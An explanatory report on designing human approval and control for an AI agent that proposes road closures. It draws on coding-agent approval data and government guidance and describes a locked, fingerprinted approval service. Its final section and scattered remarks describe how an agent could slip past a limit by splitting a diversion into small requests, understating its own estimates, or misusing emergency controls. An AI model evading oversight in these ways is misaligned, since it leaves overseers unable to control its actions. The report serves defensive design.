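Programmers who use coding agents get frequent permission requests and approve nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of requests. Like a low override rate, that figure alone doesn't show whether people were still reading the requests.

Many users let AI agents act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code do this in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked. This suits programming better than traffic control, because a programmer can restore an earlier version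 of the code, but a city can't undo a detour that drivers have already taken.

Developers responded by reducing the number of approval requests. Anthropic first let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, which cut requests by 84% in the company's own use. It then offered a mode in which a classifier makes many of the approval decisions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

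That miss rate may be tolerable where the remaining errors are easy to reverse. For road closures, it is too high for the classifier to replace a person, though the classifier could still stop some bad proposals before they reach one. The sandbox is more useful for a city. If an agent can read data, run simulations and write drafts without approval, its operators need to review only the actions that would affect the road.

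### What governments advise

Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data from the start and to require human approval at set checkpoints, particularly before serious or irreversible actions. It also addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and advises organisations to keep human oversight effective over time.

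In 2026, the cyber-security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which focuses on limiting damage. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and giving an agent no more access than it needs. They also recommend that people approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are. They prioritize reversibility over efficiency.

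Both documents recommend narrow access and human approval for serious actions. Singapore's framework focuses more on whether the human approver can do the job, while the security agencies' document focuses more on what happens when the agent misbehaves. A city needs to address both, and it still has to decide exactly what an approval permits.

### A design for closing one road

Suppose a lorry spills diesel at 5:40 p.m. across Mill Street, an arterial road that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour towards the centre. An agent proposes closing the road for 45 minutes and sending all its traffic along Park Road, past the hospital's ambulance entrance. The street, the numbers and the overall design are invented, but several parts of the design have precedents. The table separates these precedents from this report's synthesis.

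| Part of the design | What sources report or recommend | What the synthesis adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent | Caltrans agents that fetch data and write drafts, in the account by the California Department of Technology; narrow access, in government guidance | A single outlet, a queue of proposals |
| Separate executing service | Anthropic's check that blocks an action before the tool runs | A service without a language model that alone can control signs and signals |
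| Approval of one exact plan | Human approval of serious actions, in government guidance | The fingerprint, the expiry times and the single use |
| Approval screen | Experiments on reviewers and the failures in New York and Baltimore County | The choice and order of the items |
| Approvers and silence | Experience in San Diego and Dallas | The ambulance service's separate say |
| Counting small steps together | None | All of it |

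The agent can read detectors, cameras and the register of roadworks, and run simulations, but it can write only to the queue of proposals. It has no password for the signs and no email account, so it can't divert traffic or persuade another agency to do so.

The executing service is a small conventional program. It accepts a plan only as a list of commands, such as the message for each sign, the timings for each junction and the start and end points of the Mill Street closure. It rejects any plan that breaks a fixed rule, for example by cutting a pedestrian crossing time below the legal minimum. If the plan passes, the service locks the list and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the plan.

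When the duty traffic manager approves, the service stores the fingerprint with the manager's name and two times. The closure must begin by 5:50, and the plan runs until 6:30. Before sending any command, the service computes the fingerprint again and checks that:

- it matches the approved one;
- the approver had authority over every road in the plan;
- nobody has withdrawn the approval;
- the start time has not passed;
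- no one has used the approval already.

If the agent moves the detour by one street, the fingerprint no longer matches and the manager has to review the detour again. The check on withdrawal addresses the problem at Kenwood High School, where a cancelled alert remained in a screenshot. A copy of an approval has no effect because the service checks only the current record.

Mill Street should stay closed until someone at the scene confirms that the surface is clean, because reopening it automatically at 6:30 could send cars onto diesel. The expiry time applies only to the permission to use Park Road, and the service asks for a new decision ten minutes before that permission expires.

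### What the approver needs to see

A simple queue calculation shows that the detour would block the ambulance entrance on Park Road, which the manager could miss. Park Road normally carries 700 vehicles an hour, and the junction at its far end can let through 1,600. The detour would raise the flow to 1,900, so a queue would grow by 300 vehicles an hour, or five a minute. The ambulance entrance is 600 metres back from that junction. At seven metres per vehicle in a single lane, 86 vehicles would fill that distance, so the queue would reach the entrance after about 17 minutes. It would block the entrance for about 37 minutes, including the time it takes to shrink after Mill Street reopens.

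The alternative is to send half the diverted traffic around the ring road. Park Road would then carry 1,300 vehicles an hour and no queue would form, but 450 drivers would each lose 18 minutes.

| | All traffic on Park Road | Half on the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay to drivers | About 113 hours | 135 hours |
| Ambulance entrance | Blocked for about 37 minutes | Clear |

An agent told to minimise delay would recommend Park Road and correctly report that the plan saves 22 hours. The manager can see the objection to the plan only if the screen shows who it would harm as well as the total time saved.

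The service should build the screen from the locked plan and the city's own data. If the agent wrote it, a persuasive summary could differ from the commands that the manager was approving. The screen would contain:

- **Evidence:** the latest camera image with its time, and whether firefighters or police have confirmed the spill;
- **Route:** a map of the detour with hospitals, schools and roadworks marked;
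- **Alternatives:** the ring-road plan and the option of doing nothing, with the same figures for each;
- **Harm:** the ambulance entrance, the time at which the queue would reach it, and the bus routes affected;
- **Reversal:** how fast the old signal timings can return, and roughly how many drivers would already be on the detour;
- **Unknowns:** for example, that nobody has yet spoken to the ambulance service.

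The agent's explanation comes last, for managers who want it. Rejecting a plan must take no more effort than approving it. The city can test whether managers notice a blocked entrance by deliberately sending them plans that block one.

### Who may answer, and what happens if nobody does

Traffic agencies already have a method for dividing responsibility for such decisions. NOCoE's *Cybersecurity for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026) recommends settling who does the work, who owns the outcome, who gives advice and who is kept informed. On Mill Street, the duty traffic manager decides, the head of traffic operations answers for the result, and the bus company is kept informed.

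The ambulance service needs more than an advisory role because only it knows whether a patient is ten minutes away, so its duty officer has to approve any plan that sends traffic past the entrance. The manager can adopt the ring-road plan without that approval, so an officer who is busy with an emergency call doesn't delay the closure. In San Diego, an agency that didn't respond could block a whole plan, while here it can block only the use of the route it is there to protect.

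No answer from either approver counts as a refusal. If the traffic manager hasn't answered after two minutes, the request goes to a named deputy, while the signs on Mill Street show a standard warning that engineers approved in advance.

Some emergencies can't wait two minutes. Police and firefighters at the scene can close the road with cones and a vehicle, and no software should be able to overrule them. A control room operator can also use an emergency control, without a second opinion, to show Mill Street as closed on the signs for 15 minutes under a prepared plan. The operator gives a reason afterwards, and a supervisor reviews it the same day. The agent has no access to this control because an agent that tends to persist could learn to call everything an emergency. Operators might overuse it too, so the city should count how often they use it.

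The log has to record the approver's name and decision, the locked plan and its fingerprint, what the approver saw on the screen, when they opened and answered the request, each command sent, and the traffic that followed. It also keeps refused and expired requests. The service writes the log, and the agent can only read it. Anthropic found the false tip in Philadelphia by reviewing its transcripts, but only after nearly 12 weeks, so someone at the city should review a sample of the log every week.

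The full procedure would be far too slow for ordinary signal timings. A city could let the agent's timing proposals go straight through the service within fixed limits, such as lengthening or shortening a green light by up to five seconds. The full procedure is practical for closures because a city has only a few each day.

### Small steps that add up to a closure

The effect of a limit on what the agent can do without approval depends on how its actions are counted. Suppose the service requires approval only for a measure that diverts more than 500 vehicles an hour. If each request is counted separately, the agent could divert all traffic from Mill Street without approval by making four requests that each stay below the limit.

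| Request | Vehicles diverted per hour | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Close one lane | 300 | 300 |
| Shorten the green light leading into Mill Street | 250 | 550 |
| Ban a turn into Mill Street | 280 | 830 |
| Advise drivers to use Park Road | 370 | 1,200 |

The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone. If large requests are often refused while small ones go through, an agent that tries again after each refusal will end up making small ones. Watching for congestion would not give much warning either, because Park Road can take 900 more vehicles an hour and the queue towards the ambulance entrance begins only with the fourth request.

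The solution is for the service to add up the expected effects of all measures still in force on each road, include the one requested, and apply the limit to that total. The second request brings the total to 550, so the service holds that request and shows the manager both measures as one plan.

The sum has to cover a place rather than an agent, because otherwise two agents could each divert 400 vehicles past the same hospital. A measure has to count for as long as it lasts, because a total that reset every hour would reward an agent for waiting. The estimates should come from engineers' tables or the service's own model, since an agent that supplied them could understate the effects of its requests. The sum will sometimes count a driver twice, when a closed lane and a banned turn affect the same car. The service will then ask for approval slightly too often, which is safer than asking too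 seldom as long as approval requests remain rare.

Estimates can be wrong, so the service should also measure actual traffic. If traffic past the hospital rises more than 500 vehicles an hour above normal for that time of day, the service stops accepting changes nearby and calls the manager, whether the cause is one agent, several agents or a football match.
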